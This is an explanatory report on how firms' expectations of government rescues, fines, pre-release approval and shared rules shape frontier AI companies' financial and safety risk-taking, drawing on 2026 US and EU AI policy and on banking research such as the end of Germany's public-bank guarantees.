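# Does expected future regulation make AI firms take more risk or less?

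## What the question means and what AI companies can expect from governments

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies work under few laws written specifically for them, and they expect more. What they think a government will do in two or five years affects how much they borrow today, how many data centres they order and how long they test a model before selling it. Economists have studied this kind of anticipation for decades in banking, pharmaceuticals and other heavily regulated industries. It can lead firms to take more risk or less, depending on what they expect. The same question now arises for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

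Suppose an AI company's executives must decide how much computing power to order and when to release their next model. They might order heavily and release early because they expect the government to rescue the company if things go wrong, since by then it will matter too much to the economy or national defence to be allowed to fail. Or they might order less and test for longer because they expect the government to punish the company with fines, lawsuits or a forced shutdown if things go wrong. Both are plausible, and both can even be true of the same company in the same month, because spending and release are separate decisions and different parts of a government may act on each.

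### Two kinds of risk

In this report, "risk" can mean financial risk or safety risk. Financial risk is the chance that a firm cannot meet its debts and spending commitments. Safety risk is the chance that a firm's product or research harms people outside the firm, for example when criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers.

Safety risk and financial risk can move in opposite directions. A company that delays a finished model for three months of extra testing lowers its safety risk but raises its financial risk, because it keeps paying rent on its data centres while it waits. Releasing the model immediately to bring in subscriptions when cash is short does the reverse. So the claim that a policy "makes AI companies take more risk" is unclear unless it specifies which kind of risk.

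Expected state action means what a firm or investor thinks a government will do later, including how likely the action is, when it will come and how large its effects will be. One form that protects the firm is a backstop, which is state support that people expect to absorb losses the firm or its creditors would otherwise bear. Some backstops are set out in law, such as deposit insurance at banks. Economists call a backstop an implicit guarantee when creditors count on it even though it has no basis in law. An implicit guarantee can be worth money to a company long before any crisis, because a lender who thinks the Treasury would repay the company's bonds will accept a lower interest rate on them, and the company can then borrow more. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

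A deterrent, by contrast, is an expected penalty, liability or restriction that makes a risky choice less attractive now. How well it works depends partly on how much the firm has to lose. Franchise value, also called charter value, is the future profit that a firm gives up if it fails or the state shuts it down. A company that expects twenty profitable years has reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine, while a company close to bankruptcy has little future profit to lose.

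### Four things "regulation" can mean

People use "regulation" loosely to mean almost any government involvement. Four kinds matter here because each gives executives a different reason to change their plans.

A rescue moves losses from the firm and its lenders to taxpayers. It can be a loan, a guarantee, a purchase of shares or a large government contract awarded when the firm needs money. Governments often say beforehand that they will not rescue firms, but lenders often doubt them, because in a crisis a rescue will look better than a collapse. Economists call this a commitment problem. An expected rescue affects financial risk most directly. It affects safety risk less directly, because paying off a company's lenders does not help people harmed by its model.

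Penalties and liability apply after the harm, as fines from a regulator or damages from a court. They leave the company free to choose but make bad choices more expensive. However, a company can lose only what it has, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes.

When a government requires permission before release, officials examine the model first, and the company cannot sell it until they agree. The company faces delay or refusal rather than a payment. If the officials catch a real danger, safety risk falls, but financial risk may rise because the company must keep paying for data centres while it waits for approval.

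A rule that binds all rivals changes how they compete. Executives who would like to test for longer may fear that a competitor will take their customers in the meantime. If everyone must test for longer, they have much less reason to fear this. A single law can combine common duties for everyone with fines for whoever breaks them.

### The United States in December 2026

The Trump administration came into office promising not to interfere with the AI industry, and the industry bet heavily on that promise, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The bet went wrong in the first half of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began work on an executive order. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials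 pulled one version at the last minute, when technology executives had already assembled for the signing.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a revision of a draft from May. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and public release may come later still. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Participation is voluntary on paper, and the order rules out any mandatory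 licence. The White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff, so the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the apparent cause was a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed only minor flaws that rival models could also find. The company objected to the method used, but it wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.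 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined such a law. The Commerce Secretary lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The same administration treated OpenAI more mildly. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. Approval for a broad release came on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and that the voluntary scheme is therefore a licence in all but name. The center is a liberal critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the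 Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, makes much the same judgment. The inference about OpenAI's motives is plausible, but it is weak evidence that expectations alone change behaviour, because OpenAI was responding to a direct request.

How far the government could push this in court is unclear. Just Security, a legal journal, held that the administration could not lawfully impose a licensing scheme without an existing statute to rest on or a new law from Congress. Export controls are an existing power, though one that officials had not previously used in this way. Companies can't settle the matter by reading the framework that followed from the order, either. Officials reportedly finished it in early August and kept it secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to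 publish it. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers and who may see it. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are one voice.)

In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord had no dates at first, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.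 By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the accord sets no legal penalty for missing a date. It is the closest thing the US has to a common federal rule for these rivals, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* includes a report that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

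Penalties can also come from older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The agency is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a new AI law to act.

States also impose duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with billions in revenue, so any effect the law has probably comes more from publicity than from fines.

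### The European Union

The EU, by contrast, wrote its rules down years ahead. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council changed several of the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| What applies | Date before the amendment | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
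| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |

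The long delays give little relief to frontier AI companies as model builders, because their main duties are in the top row, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those since August. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address dangers that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The AI Office can demand documents, examine models and order corrections. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 percent is €1.5 billion. The office has held this power for only four months, so executives must still guess how often it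 will impose fines.

Even dates written into law can change. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the final text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline for stand-alone systems. Companies that had prepared on time had paid for compliance more than a year early, while those that had gambled on a delay were right. In the US, anyone who took the administration's statements at face value in May would have expected no federal control over releases, but by the end of June officials had stopped one launch and narrowed another. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter blamed the uncertainty on case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, could change the situation again. An AI company's expectation of regulation is therefore a range of guesses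 about likelihood, timing and severity, and executives at two companies may hold quite different ones.

### How researchers detect the effect of an expectation

Nobody can observe an expectation directly. Economists infer it from prices or from behaviour, mostly with two research designs.

An event study measures how the price of a share or bond moves around a piece of news. The researcher first estimates how the share normally moves with the market, and then subtracts that normal movement:

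abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average return when the market is flat. If a share has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero, and the market falls 2 percent on the day a government announces a new liability law, the share would be expected to fall 3 percent. If it falls 7 percent instead, its abnormal return is −4 percent, which is a loss of $8 billion for a company worth $200 billion. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over a few days and many firms, so that one odd day does not decide the result.

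The design captures only the effect of the unexpected part of the news. If the certainty of a rescue would add $10 to a share's price, compared with no chance of one, and investors already think a rescue is 80 percent likely, the price already includes $8 of that gain and the announcement adds only $2. A small reaction can therefore mean either that the policy hardly matters or that investors already expected it. Share prices also reflect what owners expect to earn, which is different from both financial risk and safety risk. Bond prices come closer to measuring financial risk, because bondholders mainly worry about default, but they don't measure safety risk either.

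Difference-in-differences looks at behaviour instead. The researcher compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change, over the same period, in a group it does not affect:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (unaffected group after − before)

Suppose a government promises to bail out large banks but not small ones. Over the next two years, risky loans rise from 10 to 15 percent of lending at the large banks and from 10 to 12 percent at the small ones. The estimated effect of the promise is 5 minus 2, or 3 percentage points. This assumes that the share of risky loans would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the promise. Researchers test that assumption, imperfectly, by checking whether the two shares moved in parallel in earlier years.

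Anticipation is a particular problem for this design. If the large banks began making riskier loans when the first rumours spread, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect and the estimate is too low. Careful studies therefore date a policy from the first credible news of it rather than from its legal start date. Competition can also distort the comparison, because small banks may copy the large ones to keep their customers. Both problems are severe for frontier AI because there are only a handful of companies, they watch each other closely, and most of them face the same governments. That leaves almost no unaffected group to compare against, so much of the best evidence comes from industries with hundreds or thousands of firms.

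## A simple model of how expected state action changes a firm's choice

Suppose an AI company has finished a new model, and its executives can either release it now (the bold option) or test it for a few more months (the cautious option). The numbers below are invented for illustration and are in billions of dollars at today's values.

Releasing now earns the company 5 more than waiting, but it raises the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 6 percent. An accident would cost the company 150 in total: 50 in damages, refunds and repairs, and 100 in lost future profits, because the company would not survive. On average, accidents cost the company 0.02 × 150 = 3 if it waits and 0.06 × 150 = 9 if it releases now. Releasing now adds 6 to the average accident cost, which is more than the extra 5 it would earn, so the executives wait.

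In general, a company that cares only about expected profit chooses the bold option if

extra gain > extra accident probability × private loss

The private loss is what the company's owners lose in an accident, which is the direct loss plus forfeited future profits and any penalty, minus whatever the state pays. If releasing now instead of waiting adds 5 to the gain and 0.04 to the probability of an accident, the break-even private loss is 5 ÷ 0.04 = 125. The executives wait if the private loss is above 125 and release if it is below.

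In this version the accident harms people outside the firm, so the bold option adds safety risk. The same condition applies to financial risk if the bold option is to borrow heavily for data centres and the accident is a default. Most of the theory comes from banking and concerns financial risk.

Each row of the table changes one expectation and leaves everything else as it was.

| What the executives expect | Extra gain | Private loss | Extra expected cost | Choice |
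|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state action | 5 | 50 + 100 = 150 | 6 | Cautious |
| The state pays the direct loss, but the owners lose the firm | 5 | 100 | 4 | Bold |
| The state pays the direct loss and the owners keep the firm | 5 | 0 | 0 | Bold |
| A fine of 50 that the state can collect, and no rescue | 5 | 50 + 100 + 50 = 200 | 8 | Cautious |
| A coming rule that halves future profits | 5 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 4 | Bold |
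| A coming rule that shields incumbents and raises future profits to 150 | 5 | 50 + 150 = 200 | 8 | Cautious |
| An exemption worth 2 for products launched before a rule | 7 | 150 | 6 | Bold |

Both rescues lead to an early release, but the one that spares the owners is a much stronger incentive. When a rescue is uncertain and the owners would lose the firm anyway, the executives release early only if they think a rescue is more likely than not. If the owners would keep the firm, a chance of just over one in six is enough, because the rescue would then save them 150 instead of 50.

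The fine makes an early release less attractive, but it doesn't change what this company does, because the company was going to wait anyway. If an early release earned 7 more, the company would release early without the fine and wait with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a more detailed model of companies that build AI and companies that adapt it, also finds that higher fines for accidents raise total spending on safety.

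The row for the rule that halves future profits may be the most surprising. The rule might be meant to restrain the company, yet before it takes effect it makes the company more willing to take risks, because the company has less future profit to protect. A fine takes money only after an accident, whereas this rule takes profits however careful the company has been. A rule that shields incumbents, for example through a licence that newcomers cannot afford, makes the company more careful by making its future more valuable, but it harms customers and would-be rivals.

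In the last row, expected state action changes the firm's gain. Legislators often exempt products that were on the market before a rule took effect, which lawyers call grandfathering. If only an early launch qualifies, the exemption increases the gain from launching early, while an accident remains as likely and as costly as before.

A real law usually does several of these things at once. If it adds the fine of 50 and halves future profits, the private loss is back at 150 and the company waits, as it would with no law. If it combines the fine of 50 with the early-launch exemption, the company compares a gain of 7 with a cost of 8 and waits. With a fine of 20 instead, the cost would be 0.04 × 170 = 6.8 and the company would release. So knowing that a future law is "strict" or "lenient" is not enough to tell whether expecting it makes a company take more risk or less.

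The choice also flips suddenly, with the executives waiting if the private loss is 126 but releasing if it is 124. This is partly because they have only two options in the model, while real companies can test for two more weeks or release to a few customers. However, Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking*, found similar jumps in a fuller model of a bank that chooses its investments and funding over many years. Lax regulation, weak market power or high interest rates could tip the bank from safe to risky, which Suarez suggested might explain why solvency problems in banking appear so abruptly.

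### Future profits as a reason for caution

The idea that future profits restrain risk-taking goes back largely to a puzzle about American banks. Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks, yet the US system ran for about fifty years without major problems, until the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that banks had always had this incentive but had too much to lose by acting on it. Limited competition had made bank charters valuable for decades. When competition increased, charters lost value, and banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital (the owners' own money in the bank). Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1970 and 1986.

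In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) turned the argument into a model that closely resembles the condition above. A bank can buy a prudent asset, which has the higher average return, or a gambling asset, which pays the bank more if it succeeds but leaves depositors or their insurer with much of the loss if it fails. A regulator closes any bank that cannot repay its depositors, so the bank weighs one period of extra profit from gambling against the chance of losing its franchise value. Competition reduces the profit from the prudent asset, and when competition is strong enough, the bank gambles.

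In their model, a safety rule can also have opposing effects on risk. A capital requirement forces the owners to put more of their own money into the bank, so they lose more if it fails. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits, which gives the owners less reason to keep the bank from failing. In the AI company example, a similar rule would raise the direct loss but cut future profits from 100 to 50. The company would then stay cautious only if the direct loss rose from 50 to more than 75. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that a capital requirement can make banks prudent, but only if regulators set it wastefully high. They recommend combining it with a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors, which raises the banks' future profits.

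How much risk a firm takes here depends on the profit it still expects to earn. Perotti and Suarez (2001), in *Last Bank Standing*, found that high concentration in today's market does not reduce speculative lending and may even increase it. But in their model, letting solvent banks take over failed ones reduces it very effectively. Each bank then has a reason to lend carefully, because it expects a period of weaker competition if it survives a rival's failure. When one bank lends recklessly, the others therefore gain more from being careful.

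Newer data make it harder to rely on this mechanism. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò (2025) studied a large sample of US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found the reverse of Keeley's pattern. Banks with higher franchise value, on a standard measure, later had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. This result calls for some care, partly because profits from government guarantees are associated with higher franchise value in the same data, so a bank may be valuable partly because investors expect the state to support it. De Nicolò also found that standard models support the incentive itself, but that valuable banks need not be safer once competition and managers' interests are taken into account.

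The ECB (2025), the euro area's central bank, still supports the idea, writing that a valuable base of depositors may reduce a bank's incentive to take risks. But De Nicolò's sample, which is much more recent than Keeley's, is a good reason not to treat a high valuation as evidence of caution. The link could be even weaker for an AI company, which investors may value highly because they expect it to expand boldly.

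### When a rescue makes firms more careful

In the table, both rescues led the company to take more risk. Economists have found conditions under which an expected rescue has the opposite effect, because a guarantee changes the value of survival as well as the losses from failure. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) describes two opposing effects. Creditors who expect a rescue stop monitoring the bank and charging it for risk, which encourages risk-taking. But the bank also borrows more cheaply, so its charter is worth more and it has more to lose. The paper treats the net effect as an empirical question.

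Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003), in *Bank bailouts*, describe a form of rescue that leads banks to take less risk. In the 1999 version of the paper, a central bank publicly commits in advance to saving banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe recession. Banks then have less reason to fear being wiped out by something they cannot control, so their future becomes more valuable to them. This "value effect" outweighs the moral hazard.

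Suppose the AI company's future profits would be worth 150 if it were sure to survive the next recession. They are worth only 100 today because there is a one-in-three chance that a recession will destroy the company. If the state promises to save it from a recession but not from its own accidents, the value of its future profits rises to 150. The expected cost of an early release then rises from 6 to 8, so the company has more reason to wait. The promise works only if executives believe both parts of it. If they suspect that officials would also rescue the company after an accident it caused, the calculation moves back towards the bold rows of the table. This commitment problem is a serious obstacle to this kind of policy.

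Other firms can also create dangers that a company cannot control. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, studied contagion, in which one bank's failure brings down another. They compare a bank facing contagion to a passenger on a plane that will probably crash, who has little reason to watch their cholesterol. A rescue that stops contagion is like a parachute, because it makes it worthwhile again for the bank to limit its own risks.

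Their model has two banks, each of which decides how carefully to monitor its borrowers. More monitoring raises the probability q that the bank's own loans pay off, but it costs money. If one bank fails, there is a probability α that it drags down the other, however careful the other has been. With probability θ the government rescues a failing bank, which prevents the contagion. The owners of the rescued bank then keep a share δ of the profits they would have made if their loans had paid off. For a given level of care at the other bank, a higher chance of rescue makes a bank more careful if

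α × (1 − q of the other bank) > δ

The left side is the probability that the other bank fails and takes this one with it. The right side measures how generously the rescue treats owners. If the other bank has a 10 percent chance of failing and contagion follows half the time, the left side is 0.05, so the expectation of a rescue encourages care only if owners keep less than 5 percent of their profits. If the banking system is close to a crisis, with a 40 percent chance of failure and contagion three times out of four, the limit rises to 30 percent. (These figures are invented as well.)

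Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski say this result matters most for a fragile banking system whose rules leave little to the owners of failed banks. They also consider two reasons it might not hold. First, banks that expect a rescue may spend less on protection against contagion, although the result still holds if that protection is expensive. Second, governments may be more likely to step in when many banks fail together. Banks that expect this have a reason to make the same bets as other banks, and if the rescue is also generous to owners, expecting it can increase risk.

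AI companies may not resemble banks in this respect. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski point out that when a car company goes bankrupt, its competitors gain customers, whereas a bank's failure threatens other banks. Contagion between AI companies could come through shared lenders, or through public opinion after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the sector. Repaying one company's lenders would do little to stop contagion through public opinion. The argument that rescues can encourage care therefore applies better to financial risk than to safety risk.

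The effect of a rescue on risk also depends on who receives the money. In the model in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016), rescuing owners always increases risk, while rescuing lenders can increase or reduce it. A guarantee to lenders makes borrowing cheaper, so the bank keeps more of the proceeds if its loans pay off and has more reason to monitor them. But the guarantee also removes a deterrent, because lenders who would have noticed reckless behaviour and charged more interest for it no longer need to.

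The model's equations imply that a guarantee makes the bank more careful only if the share of its debt held by lenders who cannot see its risks is larger than its probability of repaying. This condition is hard for a fairly safe bank to meet, because a bank with a 90 percent chance of repaying would need such lenders to hold more than 90 percent of its debt.

This version of the model also assumes that borrowing is fixed, as it might be for a bank under a capital requirement. When the bank chooses how much to borrow, expecting a rescue leads it to borrow more, and risk rises in every case. Cordella and colleagues think their model could apply to some extent to large companies outside finance, although rescues are less common there. AI companies face no capital requirement, so the version with freely chosen debt fits them better. It suggests that if AI companies and their lenders came to expect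 a rescue, the companies would borrow more and take more financial risk.

### What the model leaves out

The company in the example decides alone, but in reality the extra gain from an early release depends on what rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that can either race ahead or keep pace with progress in safety research. The further the leader gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. When the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, because each company does what it expects the other to do. The same beliefs about the government can therefore lead companies either to race or to hold back. Pacing becomes more likely when safety research progresses faster, the danger of disaster is greater, or the companies are more patient.

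A firm's response to regulation is also harder to predict when companies build on each other's work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the companies that adapt a model spend less on safety when its original developer has spent more. A legal minimum for the adapters has no effect if it is no higher than what they already do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which a regulator announces minimum safety standards, the developer of a general-purpose model decides how much to invest, and specialists then adapt the model for particular uses. The specialists' decisions depend on what the developer has already done, so a rule aimed at one can change what the other spends.

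The condition also assumes that executives want what is best for the owners, but their own gains and losses may differ from the owners'. Suppose the chief executive would receive 1 percent of the extra $5 billion from an early release, or $50 million, and would lose a job worth $500 million after an accident. The expected personal cost of releasing early is 0.04 × $500 million = $20 million, so the chief executive gains from a release that the owners should not want. A chief executive who cares about safety for its own sake might wait even when the owners would profit from a release. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski also leave managers out of their model, but they note that a rescue that protects managers gives them a reason to take more risk. Hellmann and colleagues mention an extreme case from earlier research, in which managers loot a bank through fraudulent loans even though this bankrupts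 it.

Finally, the condition includes harm to other people only if the company has to pay for it. Suppose an accident would do 2,000 of damage to the public. Releasing early then adds 0.04 × 2,000 = 80 to the expected harm. A fine of 2,000 would make the company bear that full amount only if it could pay. If everything the company owns and could ever earn is worth 200, it is judgment-proof beyond that point, meaning it cannot pay any more. Its expected cost from releasing early is then at most 0.04 × 200 = 8, so it would still release early if doing so earned it 10 more, however large the fine.

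## What banks do when they expect to be rescued

In theory, expecting a rescue can make a bank either more or less careful, so we need evidence of which effect is usually stronger. Banks are the best place to look because many have been rescued and supervisors keep detailed records of their loans and debts. Nearly all of this evidence concerns financial risk. A reckless bank mainly endangers its own lenders and insurers, so researchers measure bad loans, borrowing and insolvency rather than harm to the public.

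### Telling bad behaviour from bad luck

To detect moral hazard, researchers need to know whether each bank expected a rescue beforehand, including the healthy banks that never needed one. Comparing the risks taken by rescued banks and other banks would mislead, because only banks in trouble need a rescue. The rescued group would look riskier even if none of its managers had counted on help.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, tested whether German banks with a better chance of rescue were more likely to fall into distress between 1995 and 2006. Their working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), covers 3,517 banks. In an average year about 8 percent were in distress, meaning they would not have survived without support. Most of these (6.1 percent of all banks) received new capital, and the rest merged into healthier banks. To estimate every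 bank's chance of rescue, Dam and Koetter used the distressed banks to work out how likely a bank with given characteristics was to receive capital.

To test whether expecting a rescue makes banks take more risk, researchers need something that changes the chance of a rescue without directly changing how much risk a bank takes. Dam and Koetter used regional politics. Rescues were less likely around state elections, probably because voters disliked them, and more likely in states that had recently rescued a large share of their troubled banks. Suppose two banks have similar customers and finances, but one is in a state that usually rescues banks and the other is in a state that usually lets them fail. If banks like the first get into trouble more often, the expectation of a rescue is a likely reason.

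Banks that expect to be rescued get into trouble more often. In the published version, raising the expected chance of a rescue by two standard deviations increases the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent (6.2 to 9.9 percent in the working paper). In the simplest version of the working paper's estimates, an increase of that size takes the expected chance of a rescue from 38 to 89 percent. So moving from a doubtful rescue to a very likely one adds roughly three distressed banks per hundred. That is a lot compared with an average of eight, but about nine in ten banks stay out of distress even when they can be fairly confident of help.

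The study's main weakness is its assumption that regional politics affects risk only through the chance of a rescue. A state government could also push banks directly into making bad loans, particularly the savings banks, which belong to local governments. But when Dam and Koetter left out the savings banks, the effect became larger. The effect mostly reflects small cooperative banks. They found none among banks incorporated as public companies, but there were too few of these to draw a conclusion. The rescue money also came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, although politicians had some influence over the funds. The study therefore shows how banks respond to expected help, but they might respond differently if they expected the help to come from taxpayers.

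Supervisors may be able to limit the effect. In the working paper, Dam and Koetter compared four kinds of action: warnings, restrictions on business (such as a ban on new loans), fines, and measures aimed at managers (such as blocking an appointment). The measures aimed at managers weakened the link between expected rescue and distress, lowering the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points on average. Fines lowered it by 0.45 points, though for many banks the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Warnings did not weaken the link, and supervisors used them much more often.

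The result for managers fits the theory, but it disappears when Dam and Koetter use other measures of risk, such as bad loans or capital. The result for fines holds for most of these measures, so it is probably more reliable.

### Germany ends a guarantee with four years' notice

Dam and Koetter had to infer what banks expected. A more direct test became possible in July 2001, when Germany agreed to end a long-standing guarantee for two kinds of public bank. Savings banks are small lenders that serve local households and firms. Landesbanken are larger regional banks that belong to state governments and the savings banks, lend to big companies, and raise much of their money by selling bonds. The guarantee required the public owners of both kinds of bank to keep them supplied with capital and made the owners liable for all the banks' debts, so anyone who lent to these banks could hardly lose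 money.

Private banks complained to the European Commission in December 1999 that these government guarantees were an illegal subsidy. According to *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014), Germany and the Commission reached a compromise on 17 July 2001, far ahead of schedule. Debts from before the agreement kept their guarantee. The guaranteed banks could also issue new guaranteed debt until 18 July 2005, as long as it matured by the end of 2015. Debt issued after that date had no guarantee. So for four years these banks were reacting to a loss of protection that everyone knew was coming but had not yet happened.

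Gropp and colleagues studied how 452 savings banks responded, using data on about 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. They measured each customer's safety with a Z-score, which combines accounting ratios such as profits and sales relative to assets. A higher score means a lower risk of default. After the agreement, the average borrower's score was 7.5 percent higher and the average loan was 17.2 percent smaller. Borrowers also paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest, even though they were safer. The savings banks had cut off their riskiest customers. Germany was in recession in 2002 and 2003, when the typical applicant's finances were probably getting worse, so the improvement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

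Savings banks that had lent to riskier customers before 2001 changed the most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged risky lending. The results also hold without the data from 2000 and 2001, when banks might have hurried to make risky loans while they still could. The change had begun before December 2003, when savings banks learned that their payments into a common support fund would soon depend on how much risk they took.

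Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 German banks that had never had the guarantee. Measured by distance from insolvency, the savings banks became safer and the others became riskier. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because more than half of the estimated difference comes from the other banks becoming riskier, and some of them may have done so by taking on customers the savings banks had turned away. The finding that the savings banks' own borrowers became safer does not depend on this comparison.

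It is less clear why the savings banks became more careful. Gropp and colleagues partly credit lenders, who now had a reason to watch the banks. In the twelve weeks after the announcement, the interest on savings banks' bonds above the risk-free rate rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it barely changed at other banks. But these bonds were issued before the announcement, so they kept their guarantee and their holders had lost little or nothing. The savings banks also shifted from other debt to insured deposits, which left fewer lenders with a reason to watch them. The banks may simply have been preparing for a time when their owners would no longer have to pay.

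The Landesbanken, by contrast, took more risk. Fischer and colleagues examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, about a quarter of which had a Landesbank among the lead lenders. Before July 2001, the Landesbanken's customers were about as risky as those of other banks and paid similar interest rates. Afterwards, the Landesbanken's customers became riskier, with their Z-scores falling by 0.52 relative to those of other banks' customers. The Landesbanken did not charge for the extra risk, and their interest rates fell by 0.54 percentage points relative to other banks' rates. They also kept a larger share of each loan on their own books than before, relative to other lenders, rather than passing the risk on.

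Fischer and colleagues tracked these borrowers after they received their loans, to check whether the Landesbanken had known they were better than their accounts suggested. Over the next three years, the finances of the Landesbanken's new customers got worse compared with those of other banks' customers, which had not happened with loans from before 2001.

The change was greatest at the banks that had the most to lose. Fischer and colleagues split the eight Landesbanken in their data by how far their credit ratings fell when the guarantee ended, which they treat as a measure of lost franchise value. After 2001, the four with the largest downgrades lent to weaker companies than the other four did, and charged them about half a percentage point less. They also increased their bond sales the most while the guarantee lasted. One of them, Sachsen LB, issued 15.8 times as much public debt in the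 four years after the agreement as in the two years before it. (The unequal periods account for only a factor of two.)

Much of this money apparently went into investment funds that the Landesbanken kept off their balance sheets. These funds bought mortgage securities and other assets with loans they had to renew every few weeks. By the end of 2006, the Landesbanken had €97 billion at stake in such funds. Of this, €25 billion was at Sachsen LB, equal to 37 percent of its total assets. Rescues of Landesbanken began in 2007.

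Fischer and colleagues explain this by a fall in franchise value, the value today of a bank's future profits. The Landesbanken knew in 2001 that borrowing would later become more expensive, which immediately lowered their franchise value. But new bonds still carried the guarantee until 2005, so lenders had no reason to restrain them before then. The Landesbanken were in a similar position to the AI company in the earlier example, which faces a rule that halves its future profits, except that they also had plenty of cheap money to gamble with.

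The Landesbanken were large and still publicly owned, so they may also have taken risks because they expected a rescue even without the guarantee. This probably played a part. If it were the only reason, we would expect the banks with the most remaining support, and therefore the smallest downgrades, to have taken the most risk, but they did not. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers eight banks.

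Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that the savings banks took more risk too. Their funding costs rose after the reform because the Landesbanken passed on their own higher costs through the network of public banks, not because the savings banks' lenders had become more watchful. This reduced the savings banks' franchise value, and they responded by taking more risk.

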